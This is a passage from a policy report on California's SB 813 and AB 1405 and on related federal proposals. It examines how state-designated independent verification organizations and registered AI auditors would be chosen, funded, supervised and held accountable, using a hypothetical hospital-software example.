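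A federal proposal would require audits and license the auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. According to the Assembly privacy committee's staff, these IVOs would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it.

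The draft would protect the IVOs themselves from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That might help auditors report frankly on powerful companies, but auditors who cannot be sued have less reason to be careful, which is also a concern with California's shield. The draft would also restrict state law for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It is unclear how much this would affect SB 813, which does not require developers to do anything.

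In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require independent audits under uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

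Progress in Congress has been slow. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) considered a federal standard still only a possibility in December, though one that the midterm elections might bring closer.

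Ohio's IVO proposal is HB 628, and Connecticut's pilot program is SB 5. TechNet warned in its letter to the Assembly privacy committee that developers working across state lines could face technically incompatible sets of "best practices". Fathom sees the spread of IVOs as progress. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer welcomed the Great American AI Act as building on Fathom's model.

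Fathom's original plan assumed that developers would need a reward to let outsiders inspect their work. That now seems less true of the largest companies. The Assembly privacy committee's staff noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models. A senior OpenAI executive later endorsed compulsory federal audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. For these companies, compulsory audits have an advantage over a voluntary scheme, because their large competitors have to bear the same costs. The Illinois audit requirement would not cover most smaller developers, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, so they would need some other reason to pay an IVO under SB 813.

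## The proposed state commission and the law that passed without it

The versions of SB 813 from January to late August 2026 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. In January, McNerney proposed that the commission mainly approve private assessors, a job the 2025 bill would have given to the Attorney General. In June, he changed its main job to writing the standards that assessors would apply.

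### A commission to approve assessors

The January version of the bill, as published by CalMatters, would have placed the commission in the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and given it eight members. The Governor would have appointed six: experts on small AI companies, frontier AI, and ethics, and representatives of civil society, workers, and educational and research institutions. The other two would have been the Attorney General and the state's Director of Emergency Services, or people they chose.

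Commission members could not have worked for an AI developer or deployer, or owned shares in a company that did much AI development, except through a fund. They also could not have taken a job with an IVO for a year after leaving. The job would have paid $100 for each day of work, plus expenses. These terms might have made it hard to find people who knew AI well and were willing to give up AI jobs and shares.

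Designation would have worked much as it did in the 2025 version of the bill, except that the commission would have judged applicants' plans and could have revoked a designation. There were again five grounds for revocation. IVOs would still have certified and decertified AI models and applications.

The January text improved on the 2025 bill in two ways. First, it required each applicant to propose a definition of the undefined phrase "acceptable mitigation of risk," along with metrics and target levels. Tamarack, the imaginary certifier of hospital software, might have proposed that Osprey make no more than one dangerous suggestion in 10,000, which would have given the commission a specific number to judge.

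Second, it narrowed the rule on harm. An IVO would have risked losing its designation over a harmful model only if the harm was material and of a kind the state had approved that IVO to check for. Tamarack would have risked its designation if Osprey had recommended a fatal dose, but probably not if Osprey had insulted a patient.

The commission would also have kept a public registry of IVOs, compared their standards, and reported to the Legislature every two years on gaps and emerging risks. It would have advised state agencies that bought or regulated AI. Published comparisons could have made lenient IVOs easier to spot, which might have discouraged IVOs from competing by asking less of developers.

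The May 2025 text required the Attorney General to set minimum requirements for plans. The January text weakened this by allowing the commission to set them without requiring it to. The Senate's January floor analysis, also reproduced by CalMatters, mistakenly attributes the power to adopt regulations to the IVOs.

### A commission to write standards

The June rewrite moved the commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was about to open. Newsom had chosen Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to run the agency. The commission now had seven seats, and an amendment in July changed who would fill three of them.

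| Seat | Filled by (June) | Filled by (July) |
|---|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| Academic expert in AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accounting | President of the California Board of Accountancy, or a designee | Governor, who would choose an accountant with experience of AI and technology |
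| Attorney General | The Attorney General or a designee | The Attorney General or a designee |

An August analysis by the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff says that the Governor would have made five appointments, but the July text lists four.

The January version of the bill barred AI companies' employees from the commission, but the June version reserved two seats for companies that develop or deploy AI. It also dropped the limits on owning shares and on later jobs with IVOs. The change partly addressed the trade groups' complaint that earlier versions shut industry out. However, an executive of Larkfield could have helped write the standards for the company's own product, Osprey.

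The commission would have published two tiers of standards:

- A **minimum compliance standard** would help an auditor decide whether an AI system met the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of state law. The July text specified that this covered both how well the system worked and the company's internal controls.
- An **advanced safety standard** would help an auditor decide whether a system substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results.

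California's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A minimum standard might have required auditors to check that the chatbot gives those users a crisis hotline number, and an advanced standard might have required them to test whether it still does so after several hours of conversation.

IVOs would have specialized in the advanced tier. Assembly privacy committee staff called them "effectively super-auditors" in the July analysis reproduced by CalMatters. The commission would have written the criteria for becoming an IVO, but under the bill's definitions, the agency would have designated them.

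This version took away much of the freedom MROs would have had to choose their own requirements. Outside experts could have submitted advanced standards, but the commission would have evaluated them. An IVO would therefore have found it harder to win clients with an easy test. But the change would also have reduced competition between different approaches to safety, and that competition was a large part of Ball's case for private governance.

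### The case for and against the commission

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, thought a standing commission was the best way to deal with the speed of AI development, because technical requirements in a statute could become obsolete before they took effect, whereas a commission could keep revising its standards. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, liked that the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would check whether AI systems achieved them.

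The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, also supported the bill. It cited its 2024 recommendation that California create an AI Council, but that council was meant to oversee the state government's use of AI. The recommendation fits the January version of the commission better, because the June rewrite removed the duty to advise state agencies.

The AI safety group Encode wanted the Legislature to choose a "meaningful share" of the commission's members so that no branch of government had undue influence. McNerney agreed to amendments that gave one appointment each to the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. The amendments also let the Governor fill the accounting seat, so the Governor would still have chosen four of the seven members.

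The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It said established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more staff, or having working groups draft each standard and recommend it to the full commission. The July text included neither change. It kept working groups, but only to collect stakeholders' views.

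The Chamber's point about expertise is fair, though the commission would not have had to invent every standard. The bill required it to start by evaluating existing standards and, after a July amendment, to align its work with them where practicable.

The Chamber also asked whether the standards would have to go through California's Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to give public notice and take comments before adopting regulations. It feared that the commission could otherwise create what were in effect regulations without those safeguards. The privacy committee's staff suggested tying the standards to the act, but the July text did not mention the act. The Appropriations Committee's staff nevertheless assumed that it would apply. If they were right, every new standard would have needed a formal rulemaking, which would have weakened the argument that a commission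 could keep up with AI.

TechNet, which had already complained about conflicting rules between states, also warned of conflicting rules within California. The Legislature was still negotiating audit requirements in SB 1119 and AB 2023, the companion chatbot bills, and TechNet feared two parallel systems. The July amendments partly addressed this concern by letting companies reuse audits prepared for similar requirements.

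The state's Department of Technology also raised "serious concerns", according to the Appropriations Committee's staff. Under SB 53, the department already recommends updates to the legal definitions for frontier AI. It thought a second body on the same subject could produce competing recommendations and wear out the experts both would consult.

The same staff thought the commission's ongoing costs would probably reach tens of millions of dollars, though they could not give an exact figure. In the first year, the agency would have had to hire staff to manage the commission and AI experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards.

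### Why the commission disappeared

The commission survived the Assembly's main review of costs on 13 August, when the Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) listed only one change to the bill, the removal of its dependence on AB 1405. Eleven days later, McNerney's own amendments removed the commission and both tiers of standards.

None of the August floor analyses gives a reason. Cost may have contributed, although the Appropriations Committee had just passed the bill with the commission in it. The Department of Technology's objection may also have mattered. The department is part of GovOps, which took over choosing IVOs, so one agency could now coordinate both efforts. GovOps was also going to run the registry of auditors under AB 1405.

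### What GovOps has to do

The enacted law requires an IVO to have expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The July text had instead required expertise in judging whether AI systems exceed legal requirements.

By 1 January 2028, GovOps must publish what applicants have to submit and how it will judge them. Tamarack would have to describe its qualifications, explain how it meets the criteria, list the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and provide documents that let GovOps check its claims. GovOps must consider at least whether an applicant:

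- can assess risks and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- has enough people with technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

GovOps also needs procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These must take account of six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
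- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The option to suspend an IVO improves on the 2025 bill, under which the Attorney General could only revoke a designation. The listed reasons for acting against an IVO mostly concern its own conduct. If Osprey injured a patient despite careful testing, the injury alone would not be a listed reason to act against Tamarack. This is fairer to Tamarack, but it removes the strongest financial reason that earlier versions of the bill gave certifiers to prevent harm.

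The deadline applies only to the criteria and procedures, so GovOps could designate the first IVO after January 2028. Unlike the earlier versions, the law does not require GovOps to designate at least one organization, so GovOps can reject every applicant if none is good enough. The law sets no expiry date for a designation, although GovOps might be able to add one through its own requirements.

GovOps must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. It must also post its criteria online, review them regularly and align them with existing auditing standards where practicable.

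An IVO reports to GovOps and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes its standards and methods, and describes any changes to its application or to governance policies and funding that affect its independence. It does not have to include assessment results, although MROs would have had to report their combined results and any remedies they had ordered.

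An IVO may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In any published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

### From "financial" independence to market-rate fees

As of 24 August, the bill defined an IVO as an auditor with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. This wording might have allowed an ordinary fee, but it was unclear how large a fee could be before it counted as dependence. In June, Anthropic had suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of developers, according to the July analysis in CalMatters, but the bill provided neither.

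Two days later, McNerney dropped the word "financial." The final text lets IVOs accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Larkfield may pay Tamarack $200,000 to assess Osprey, but it may not promise another $50,000 for a favorable assessment.

This stops the most obvious kind of bribe, but Larkfield can still hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. The risk grows if Larkfield provides most of Tamarack's income. The law also directs GovOps to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, so its criteria could, for example, limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client.

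"Reasonable market rates" may be hard to establish at first. In their letter on AB 1405, the Chamber and other trade groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent," so there are few prices to compare.

The Assembly's floor analysis of the final text still says that IVOs must be "financially independent." That is misleading, because an IVO may get all its income from fees paid by the companies it assesses.

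### What the law leaves out

GovOps will judge whether Tamarack is competent, but Tamarack will propose its own tests for Osprey. The law does not tell GovOps to write AI safety standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association and the last verified opponent, said the law lacked adequate safeguards to ensure IVOs were competent and credible. It preferred national and international accreditation to a separate California system.

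The group also objected that the law's rule on court evidence refers to "identified" standards without defining them. GovOps has to "identify and consider" existing standards when it develops its criteria, so a literal reading could include a standard that GovOps considered and rejected. GovOps could prevent much of the confusion by publishing a list of the standards it considers suitable.

The law also does not require IVOs to certify or decertify models. If Tamarack finds that Osprey recommends dangerous doses, SB 813 does not require Tamarack to warn hospitals or the state. Larkfield can keep selling Osprey, subject to other laws. Larkfield also does not have to be assessed.

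Anthropic supported the law as a "simple but important step" and said more work was needed to ensure that developers had to accept independent evaluation. The best argument for SB 813 seems to be that a later law requiring such evaluation would work better if California already knew which assessors were competent.

### The registry of AI auditors

AB 1405, which became Chapter 178 on the same day, regulates a larger group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with GovOps from 1 January 2029. SB 813 uses the same term for audits of internal controls.

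| | Registration under AB 1405 | Designation under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Anyone offering or conducting a covered AI audit | Nobody, unless they want to be an IVO |
| What it involves | Giving GovOps information, paying an annual fee and following rules of conduct | Satisfying GovOps of expertise in assessing AI risks |
| When GovOps must be ready | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
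| Possible consequence of misconduct | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or termination of the designation |

Registered auditors must give the company a signed report and may not seek a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version dropped this ban, according to CalMatters. Members of the public can report misconduct to GovOps. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements. If GovOps finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

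Anthropic said that auditors check a company's internal controls, while IVOs test the models themselves. SB 813 distinguishes the two roles less clearly. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but an IVO need not conduct audits of compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency."

A strict reading of the definitions might exclude a laboratory that only tests whether models can help people make biological weapons, even though it seems to be the kind of specialist the law should attract. GovOps will need to settle this before it accepts applications. SB 813 largely leaves assessment methods to the IVOs, although CIO Dive reported that it establishes how these organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

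### Putting the law into effect

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. In December 2026, its deadlines were still more than a year away. Newsom's term also ends in January 2027, so his successor's administration will have to carry out most of the work. When he signed the two bills, Newsom said that AI would "demand sustained action from every level of government," according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

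Funding could be a problem. GovOps estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditors' registration fees can help pay for the registry once the Legislature approves the spending. SB 813 provides no money and, unlike its January version, does not authorize fees for IVO applicants. GovOps will probably need money from the state budget to hire staff who can tell good AI assessors from bad ones.
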